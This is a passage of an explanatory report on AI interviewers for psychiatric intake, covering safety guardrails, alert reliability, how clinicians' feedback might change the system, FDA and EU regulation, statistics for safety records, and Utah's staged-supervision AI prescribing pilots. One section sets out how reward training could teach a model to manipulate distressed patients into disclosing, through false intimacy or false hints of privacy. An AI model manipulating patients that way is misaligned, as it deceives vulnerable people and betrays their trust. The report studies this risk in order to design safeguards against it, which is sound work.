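Suppose the office worker writes that she sometimes doesn't see the point of going on. The program asks whether she has thought about ending her life, and she answers, "Sometimes." It records the answer without asking for details and tells her that she can say more now or wait and talk to the psychiatrist. She starts to describe something that happened in her last job, then stops and writes that she is shaking and can't do this. The program ends the interview, tells her that someone is coming and alerts the nurse on duty.

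In this example, the nurse comes only because the patient became visibly upset. If the patient had stayed calm, the program could have moved on to questions about sleep and appetite, and she might have sat in the waiting room for half an hour. The proposed stop rule depends on emotional cues, but a patient can describe a plan for suicide calmly. The alert should also depend on what the patient says. A clinician should hear about any mention of suicidal thoughts before the patient leaves, and about a plan immediately.

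Each guardrail also depends on people and arrangements outside the program:

| Guardrail | What it needs | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the depth | The program recognises indirect remarks, and a clinician asks the remaining questions the same day | Nobody asks them |
| Let the patient choose | The patient knows who will read her answers, and the summary records that she preferred not to say | The clinician takes her silence for a "no" |
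| Stop and alert | The program detects distress, someone is on duty, and the clinic has set a response time and named a second person to call | A distressed patient sits alone in front of a chat that has ended |

Detection may be the hardest part, since Jung and colleagues' program was unreliable at it. Software that receives only text cannot distinguish a patient who has stopped typing because she is crying from one who has gone to get a glass of water.

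The researchers did not test any of the three guardrails. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) tried a similar stop rule in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, with volunteers in Iran who chatted with an AI interviewer through a website. If the program recognised urgent danger, it stopped the interview, showed a fixed message about where to get help and flagged the conversation for a person to review. It did this in six of 113 interviews, or about 5%. At that rate, a clinic with 20 first interviews a day would get about one alert daily, though psychiatric patients may trigger more.

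Two psychologists reviewed 101 of the transcripts and raised concerns about how the program had handled a crisis in two of them. The study's records show that the program displayed its messages and flagged the conversations, but they don't show how quickly anyone responded or whether anyone followed up, which a hospital would need to know.

A clinic can check its staffing before it relies on such alerts. Before the main Boston trial, Brodeur and colleagues ran a pilot with ten patients, then paused recruiting until staff had reviewed all the data to check that the live supervision worked. A psychiatric clinic could do the same and send practice alerts at busy times to see how long a nurse takes to arrive.

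### How much does the program need to confirm?

A single question may not be enough to confirm even the minimum. In the Johns Hopkins pilot, a simulated patient answered a question about self-harm with "not really", added that they sometimes got tired of everything, and said they weren't going to do anything. GPT-4o's next question was about concentration. A program with a strict depth limit could also move on here without breaking its rule, because it had asked about self-harm and received something like a "no".

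*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* describes a clinician who, after getting a similar answer, asked about the patient's outlook, hopelessness, and any passive thoughts of death. When the patient said it was hard to explain, the clinician asked again directly. The researchers had instructed the simulated patients not to mention self-harm unless the interviewer asked directly and carefully.

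*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists a similar mistake. An AI asked a patient with depression one question about self-harm and concluded that there were "no red-flag safety concerns". In another example, the AI asked about current suicidal thoughts but not about past attempts or family history. These examples don't show how often such mistakes happen.

The program should therefore at least try to get a clear answer, not just ask the question. If the patient hedges, it can ask once more in plain words. If the answer is still unclear, it should alert a clinician and pass on the patient's exact words, marked as unresolved. This way, the program avoids detailed probing and doesn't record "not really" as "no" in the summary.

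### Which rules may feedback change?

If the psychiatrist tells the program to skip the question about suicide because she always asks it herself, a colleague covering for her may assume that the program has asked it. A program that learns from edits could even drop the question without being told to, if she deletes mentions of suicidal thoughts from its summaries because she records them elsewhere.

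Clinicians who review the interviews may not notice that the question is gone, and a filter can't restore it. For example, the program that enforces g-AMIE's ban on medical advice can rewrite a bad reply, but it has nothing to rewrite when a question is missing. Schmidgall and colleagues make this point about their own model and recommend a checklist that keeps the interview open until the AI has asked the mandatory safety questions. They also suggest a separate monitor that looks for danger signs the AI hasn't explored during the conversation, and a check by a clinician at the handoff.

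A fixed minimum would suit some patients badly. A woman who talked to her doctor about suicidal thoughts this morning may not want to start again with a machine. Timing matters too. Schmidgall and colleagues illustrate their training with two simulated interviews. In one, the model asks about sensitive subjects too early, the patient denies any problem, and the model misses a crisis. In the other, the model builds trust first and the patient discloses the crisis. The researchers designed their simulated patients to react this way, so the interviews are not evidence of how real patients would react. But a rule requiring the question in the first two minutes could easily produce false reassurance.

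This is a good argument against fixing the wording and timing, but a weak one against requiring the question at all. A clinic could divide the rules like this:

| Subject | What clinicians can adjust | What feedback cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | The wording, the timing and what the program asks first | The program asks before the interview ends |
| Trauma | Whether the program asks if something happened | The program does not press for details |
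| Refusal to answer | How the program offers to move on | The program accepts the refusal and reports it |
| Alerts | Additional signs that trigger an alert | The existing triggers stay on |

For the woman who has already talked to her doctor, a named clinician could take over the question. The software would record this and remind the clinician if the answer was still missing at the end of the appointment. The exception would apply only to this patient. The minimum could also be wrong, so the clinic needs a way to revise it, but a comment from one psychiatrist should not be enough to change it.

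### Could a model learn to manipulate patients?

Schmidgall and colleagues trained their model on simulated patients who hide important facts until the interviewer earns their trust. In their October 2026 paper, they warn that rewarding a model for getting guarded patients to talk could teach it manipulative shortcuts. Good clinicians also help these patients talk, but reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, manipulative or not.

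The scoring could lead to this. During training, a model earns up to 3 points for good clinical work and loses 2 for missing a danger sign. In the evaluation version of the score, rapport and communication make up two elevenths of the clinical part. If training used the same weights, perfect rapport and communication would be worth about 0.55 points (3 × 2/11). A model could therefore gain more by getting a patient to reveal a danger sign than it would lose by treating her badly.

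Bullying patients into talking would probably fail, because the simulated patients say less when the interviewer handles them poorly. False intimacy might work better. The program could claim to care about the patient as a friend, or hint that the conversation is private even though the psychiatrist will read every word. A simulated patient that opens up in response to warmth may reinforce this tactic, and it will not feel betrayed afterwards. None of the eight safety penalties in training specifically covered pressuring or misleading a patient into talking.

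The researchers do not report that their model did any of this, but they consider it a particular risk for people in distress, who may see a program as a person and grow attached to it. So they want safeguards outside the trained model, including clinician oversight and fixed rules for escalating acute risk.

Clinician feedback could create the same incentive on a smaller scale. If the psychiatrist praises only the interviews in which patients reveal a lot, the program may learn to push patients to disclose more. She should rate an interview just as highly when the patient declined to answer and the program respected that. Mohammadi and colleagues' interviewer had written guidance to ask guarded patients shorter questions and to respect a refusal. The clinic should also ask patients afterwards whether they felt pressured.

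### How reliably do medical chatbots escalate danger signs?

ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives health advice to the public. It is not an AI interviewer, but it also has to recognise emergencies. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, researchers tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, and compared its answers with three physicians' judgments. The chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. Medical Economics reports that it recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but in some less obvious ones it advised patients to see a physician within 24 to 48 hours.

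Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' institution, also mentions serious concerns about ChatGPT Health's safeguards for suicidal users. The chatbot is supposed to show a banner linking to a crisis line. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* reports that the banner appeared reliably after vague statements about suicide. But it usually did not appear when a fictional patient described a concrete plan and also supplied normal laboratory results, even though such results don't show that a suicidal patient is safe.

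According to Medical Brief, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool and that the company continually updates the model. The current version may well do better, but a clinic can copy the study's method by adding irrelevant good news to a test case and checking that its interviewer still sends the alert.

Schmidgall and colleagues' trained model had instructions to escalate acute risks, but it failed to treat an emergency as urgent in about one in eight safety tests. It often failed when the patient hid a crisis behind ordinary physical complaints. It also missed warning signs of acute harm in 6.2% of these tests, compared with 10.9% before training. These rates come from deliberately difficult cases and would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic.

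Broader safety scores are less informative about escalation. In *MEDPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) had nine language models interview simulated patients. GPT-5, one of the strongest, scored between 60% and 70% for patient safety and care, but this category covers much more than calling for help.

A program that sends too many alerts can also be dangerous. Suppose 5 of 100 patients need urgent help, and the program sends alerts for all five but also for 20% of the other 95. Nineteen of its 24 alerts are then false. After hurrying to several patients who didn't need urgent help, a nurse may respond more slowly to one who does.

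### Who is responsible when a handoff fails?

Jung and colleagues propose dividing the responsibility between designers and hospitals. Designers should check that the guardrails work and make sure a failure immediately brings in a human. Hospitals should define the program as a supportive tool, leave final responsibility for diagnosis with clinicians, and set rules for how staff use it and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

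It also leaves a gap, because a handoff can fail before any clinician has made a diagnosis. If the program ignores the office worker's message that she is shaking, the designers bear the most responsibility. If it sends the alert to a phone that nobody is carrying, the hospital does. If a nurse reads the alert and does nothing, she shares the responsibility, but the hospital may still be at fault for giving her three wards to cover.

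Responsibility would be harder to assign if the program had learned from a psychiatrist's feedback to treat such messages as exaggeration, because the psychiatrist gave the feedback, the designers let it affect the alerts, and the hospital used the resulting program. Designers can prevent this by not letting feedback change what triggers an alert. To assign responsibility in the other cases, the hospital needs a record of when the patient wrote the message, when the alert went out, who received it, and when that person reached the patient.

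## Who approves a changed interviewer, and when should it work with less supervision?

A safety study covers only the version of an interviewer that the researchers tested. If a clinic studies its interviewer for a year and then adds the psychiatrist's question about school, the next patient will talk to an unstudied version. (Even the patients in the Boston trial of AMIE did not all talk to the same version.) One extra question is probably harmless, but a clinic that takes feedback seriously might make 50 changes a year. It can't repeat a year-long study for each of them. If it tests none of them, it will soon be using a different program from the one it studied.

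### When does the law treat an interviewer as a medical device?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Whether an AI tool must meet device requirements depends on its intended use and what it does, according to *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a guide for telehealth companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. A program that only records a patient's answers is less likely to count as a device than one that lists depression as the most likely diagnosis.

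Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals from medical device regulation. One condition is that the professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software. Jung and colleagues' dashboard would help meet this condition, because clicking a symptom shows the patient's own words. But the exemption is for advice to professionals, and an AI interviewer also talks to patients. The psychiatrist also can't review the answer to a question the program never asked. Developers should therefore not assume that the exemption applies just because a clinician reads the summary.

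In the European Union, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to provide information for diagnosing or treating patients. An independent body usually has to assess such software before it goes on sale. An interviewer that suggests diagnoses would probably fall under these rules.

### How can a company get approval for changes it has not made yet?

The FDA lets companies describe future changes to AI software when they first apply to sell it. Once the FDA has authorised this "predetermined change control plan", the company can make the changes it covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still need a new application. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change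 Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. A plan for an AI interviewer might look like this (the limits are invented):

| Part of the plan | New required question | Retrained model |
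|---|---|---|
| Planned modification | Add up to five questions about the patient's past, each for a stated complaint | Retrain the model on corrected interviews, for the same purpose and the same kinds of patients |
| Testing protocol | The program asks the question in at least 95% of relevant test interviews, adds no more than two minutes and still asks every safety question | The model meets a separate limit for each group of patients and each safety question, and the company keeps the old weights ready |
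| Impact assessment | Less time for appetite and sleep, and more false suspicions of ADHD | Loss of older skills, and new mistakes with patients whom the corrections never concerned |

When the company writes the plan, it can foresee that clinicians will want extra questions and describe how it will test them, even though it can't know that a psychiatrist will ask for one about school. A plan to "improve the interview using clinicians' feedback" would probably be too vague, because the FDA could not tell what it was approving.

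The retrained model is harder to plan for. The developers know which interviews they will train it on, but they can't list everything that will change in its behaviour, so the testing protocol has to cover the whole interview. If the company later wants the program to recommend medicines to patients, that would change its purpose, which is a good reason for a new application.

Corrections that apply to a single clinic complicate approval, because if 40 clinics each add their own questions, the company has 40 versions to test. It could limit the number by letting clinics choose from a set of questions that it has already tested together.

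### What does EU law require of a system that keeps learning?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as "high-risk" if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment. Three of its rules are relevant to progressive learning.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it.

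Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output affects what it learns from later. Suppose the interviewer rarely identifies possible ADHD. Its summaries then point to depression, and some busy psychiatrists record depression without asking further. If developers train the next version on those records, it will learn from even fewer ADHD diagnoses and ask about childhood even less. Developers could reduce this risk by including training data from patients whom a clinician has assessed independently of the interviewer's summary.

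Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's plan, and a company could probably use much of the same material for both.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules, which for AI in medical devices now start in August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU's existing rules on medical devices apply in the meantime.

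### How much does a run of safe interviews prove?

Neither set of rules specifies how many interviews a version must complete before it counts as safe. Statistics can at least show how much evidence of safety a clean record provides.

Suppose a serious event, such as a missed emergency, happens in a share p of interviews. If the interviews are independent, the probability of seeing no such event in n interviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

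(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 3% of interviews had a serious event, a clinic would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 interviews. So 100 interviews without a serious event rule out rates much above 3%, but the true rate could still be 2%.

| Interviews without a serious event | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

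A clinic needs about 3,000 interviews without an event to show that the rate is below 0.1%. At 20 first interviews a day, this takes about seven months. If one event occurs, the clinic needs about 4,700 interviews in total.

These figures assume that someone notices every event. If reviewers catch only half of them, the clinic needs 6,000 clean interviews instead of 3,000.

The bound also applies to the average across all patients, and the rate can be much higher among those who need urgent help. If 5% of patients need urgent help, 3,000 interviews include only 150 of them. Even if the program sent an alert for all 150, it could still miss up to 2% of such patients. A clinic would need 60,000 ordinary interviews to lower that bound to 0.1%, so it has to rely partly on difficult test cases, which show how the program handles dangerous situations but not how often they will occur.

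### How much of the record survives an update?

The 3,000 clean interviews came from the old version, so they are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

Suppose the clinic adds the childhood question with a coded rule that takes effect only when a patient describes trouble concentrating, as half of all patients do. For the other half, the software sends the model exactly the same instructions as before, so the 1,500 earlier interviews with those patients still count and support an upper bound of 0.2% for them. The clinic should start a new count for patients with trouble concentrating. After 300 clean interviews, the bound for this group is 1%. If the clinic instead put the question in the main prompt, every patient's interview could change, and it would be harder to justify keeping any of the count.

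Retraining also affects every interview. The developers could replay old transcripts and check how often the new model would ask the same next question as the old one. If it almost always does, the old model's record is still fairly informative about the new one. But once the new model asks a different question, nobody knows how the patient would have answered it.

Statisticians sometimes handle this by giving old data less weight:

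upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (new interviews + w × old interviews)

Here w is between 0, which discards the old record, and 1, which keeps all of it. With 500 new interviews and 3,000 old ones, all without serious events, a weight of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.15%, while a weight of 0.1 gives almost 0.4%. The formula doesn't determine the right weight, so someone has to choose it based on the kind of change and the test results. They should preferably do this before seeing the new interviews, because a company that wants to release its update has a reason to choose a high weight.

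Frequent updates therefore leave less evidence about the safety of each version. A clinic that conducts 100 interviews a week and changes the model every week cannot show from one version's record alone that serious events happen in fewer than 3% of interviews. If it updates the model every three months instead, it can show a limit of about 0.23% for each version, but patients wait up to three months for a better interview. The clinic could add urgent corrections immediately as narrow rules and save the rest for the next round of training.

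### How do doctors in training earn independence?

Medical schools and hospitals have a similar problem with trainees, who change as they gain experience. Many of these institutions now grant independence one task at a time. In 2005, the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate proposed basing these decisions on "entrustable professional activities", pieces of clinical work, such as taking a history, that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee is ready. A psychiatric resident might take histories with her supervisor down the corridor but still need the supervisor in the room when she assesses a suicidal patient.

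A common scale has five levels of supervision. The first four could apply to an AI interviewer roughly as follows:

| Level | Resident | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches | Suggests questions during a human's interview, but the patient never sees them |
| 2 | Acts with the supervisor present | Interviews while a clinician watches live |
| 3 | Acts with the supervisor nearby, who checks the work | Interviews alone, and a clinician reads every transcript before seeing the patient |
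| 4 | Acts without supervision | Interviews alone, and a clinician reads every summary but only some transcripts |

At the fifth level, the trainee supervises others. An AI interviewer has no need to reach it.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, includes a similar idea among several long-term possibilities for regulation. An AI system would get something like a physician's licence after training that the FDA evaluates and a "digital residency" that the state monitors.

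### Does the comparison with trainees hold?

An update can reach every patient at once, while a resident who picks up a bad habit can harm only the patients she sees. If 40 clinics that each do 20 interviews a day install an update that drops an essential question in 5% of interviews, 40 patients a day will not be asked that question. The company should therefore release each update to one clinic first and extend it to the others only after checking the results.

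A language model's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on related ones, although supervisors also assume, with some reason, that a resident who is careful about one task will be careful about similar ones. The model in Thawinwisan and colleagues' study covered nearly all the family history items but missed more than half of the social history items. A clinic that trusts its interviewer with one subject should test it separately on the next.

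Trust in a resident depends partly on whether she knows when to call for help. A program's stated confidence doesn't reliably show when it needs help, since AMIE's was unrelated to whether it was right. A resident can also explain afterwards what she was thinking. If she does something wrong, a hospital can discipline her, a licensing board can suspend her, and a patient can sue her. None of this applies to a program, so its independence has to depend on test results and on people who are accountable for it.

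In other ways, a program is easier to supervise than a resident. Unlike a hospital training a resident, developers can repeat a test with the same 1,000 patient cases and undo a change that makes the program worse, as long as they keep the old version and the test cases. An interviewer's independence can therefore depend on stricter evidence than hospitals ask of residents.

### How has Utah staged independence in practice?

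Utah lets companies try out AI products under contracts in which the state agrees not to enforce certain rules. Under one such contract, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Unlike an AI interviewer, the program makes a treatment decision, but it first takes a short history, asking about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in the patient's health. It can renew about 190 common medicines, including antidepressants, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

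The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties have signed, sets out three phases. In the first, physicians review every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. In the second, they review every decision afterwards, and in the third they check a sample. The agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients overall, and Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figure. Fortune (2026) instead reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine.

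Two other Utah contracts have clearer standards for when an AI can work with less supervision. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describe the other, with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes topical acne treatments.

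| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure given | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed case that should have gone straight to a physician |

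Doctronic was still in its first phase in the latest reports. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, a Hungarian news report, said in October 2026 that a physician still had to approve every renewal.

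Whether these results are good enough depends on how one counts. A 97% result would meet Nolla's standard but not Legion's, and 91% would meet neither. Legion's standard may be too strict for such a wide range of medicines, because physicians also disagree with each other. According to the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

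Agreement also provides little evidence about rare harms. If physicians find no serious error in the first 250 patients, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is still 1.2%. If they find none in all 1,250, it is about 0.24%, or one patient in 400. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about three months, but that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

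The pilot also shows how learning can undermine a safety record. The AI did not approve 28% of the requests, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those it escalated for clinical reasons. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the 31% held for all the unapproved requests, and the company tuned the program to approve that share, it would approve about 81 of every 100 requests instead of 72. About one in nine of its approvals would then be for a request that the earlier version would not have approved. The agreement counts patients rather than versions of the software. If the count continued after such a change, the program could reach the next phase partly on the record of the earlier, more cautious version.

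Physicians outside the company had little say at first. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a physician was reviewing every renewal. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. Nolla met with the board before starting its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews.

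### Should an AI interviewer ever work with less review?

A good argument for permanent review is that an interviewer that keeps learning also keeps changing. Its reviewers also provide the feedback it learns from, so a clinic that stops reading transcripts will stop finding questions the interviewer failed to ask. Reading only a sample of transcripts finds rare mistakes slowly. Suppose an update causes a serious error in one of every 200 interviews, a clinic conducts 100 interviews a week and staff read 10% of the transcripts. Staff would take 20 weeks on average to read a transcript containing the error, and by then it would have affected about ten patients.

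But clinicians' time is limited. If a transcript takes five minutes to read, reviewing 20 interviews a day takes more than an hour and a half, enough time to see three more patients. Clinicians can also stop reading carefully once serious mistakes are rare, and full review then still takes up their time but provides little protection.

The choice is less stark for an AI interviewer than for a program that prescribes. The psychiatrist will meet the patient anyway, so she can read the summary and ask her own questions. The clinic only has to decide how many full transcripts someone should read for each task. After a few hundred good interviews, staff might check only a sample of the questions about current medicines. They should still read every answer about suicide, because a mistake there is dangerous and there are too few patients at risk to prove that the program is reliable.

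After each update, staff should again look more closely at whatever it could have changed. For the narrow childhood rule, they could read every transcript in which a patient describes trouble concentrating until they have seen perhaps 100. After retraining, they should go back to reading all transcripts for a while. The clinic would also see how much work an update creates, which might discourage it from making changes that hardly help anyone.

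### Who answers for what the interviewer has learned?

The psychiatrist who notices a missing question should be able to propose a correction but not approve it alone, because she hasn't seen how the change affects her colleagues' patients. A second clinician could check the medical reasoning, and the developers could run the tests. One named person at the clinic should then decide whether to install the update. The clinic should record the reasons, the test results and the version each patient used, so that people can later tell whether a harmful omission came from the original design or from a correction.

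Naming a physician on a prescription doesn't guarantee accountability. Under Doctronic's contract, each renewal names a physician as the prescriber. If that physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient, the state agrees not to discipline her merely because her name is on the renewal. Patients can still sue, but it is unclear how such a case would end. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not worked out whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which can compensate a patient, but someone still has to correct the software.

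An AI interviewer raises the same problem earlier in the process. If an update removes a useful question and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, the company may say that the clinic asked for the change, and the clinic may say that the company tested it. Before the first update, they should agree in their contract who is responsible for such errors, who pays for tests, and who can order a return to the old version.

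### What happens when a patient's interview becomes teaching material?

The office worker told the program about her guilt and loneliness to get help for herself. Using her words to improve the interviewer may help other patients, but it is a different purpose, and she may not expect it.

The clinic can often avoid the problem by sharing only a general correction, such as "Ask adults with trouble concentrating what they were like at school." This correction contains nothing about the patient, so the psychiatrist can submit it without sharing the interview, and developers can test it on invented patients. A demonstration in the transcript, a stored case or a round of fine-tuning uses more of what the patient wrote, so it needs a better justification.

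In the United States, federal privacy law lets a clinic use its records to improve its own care without asking each patient. A software company that handles the records for the clinic has less freedom, and its contract with the clinic limits what it may do. The law no longer protects records once someone has properly removed the identifying details, but these are hard to remove from a psychiatric interview. Even without her name, an account of an unusual accident at a small company might identify a patient to her colleagues.

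Doctronic's contract shows how difficult it is to separate training an AI from using patient data commercially. Before a patient requests a renewal, the company must disclose exactly how it will use and share her data, and she must acknowledge this. The company may not sell the data or use it for advertising or other commercial purposes, even without names. But the contract's safety plan includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. A better AI is also a more valuable product, so a patient could reasonably ask whether that training is a commercial purpose. The State of Utah lists patient data use and consent among the concerns people raised about AI in healthcare.

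A psychiatric clinic should ask a patient for permission to conduct an interview and, separately, for permission to use it for training. A patient who refuses the training use should get the same interview and appointment. The best time to ask about training is probably after the interview, when she knows what she has said. She should also be able to exclude one part, such as an account of an assault, and let the clinic use the rest.

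A patient who lets the developers train on her interview may later change her mind. The clinic can delete a stored note about her case within minutes, but it can't delete her words from a model's weights. To remove their influence reliably, the developers would have to go back to a version that predates her interview and repeat the later training without it. They can do this only if they have kept that version and a list of the interviews used in each round. Before she agrees, the clinic should tell her how long this would take and that other patients will keep using the current model until the new one is ready.
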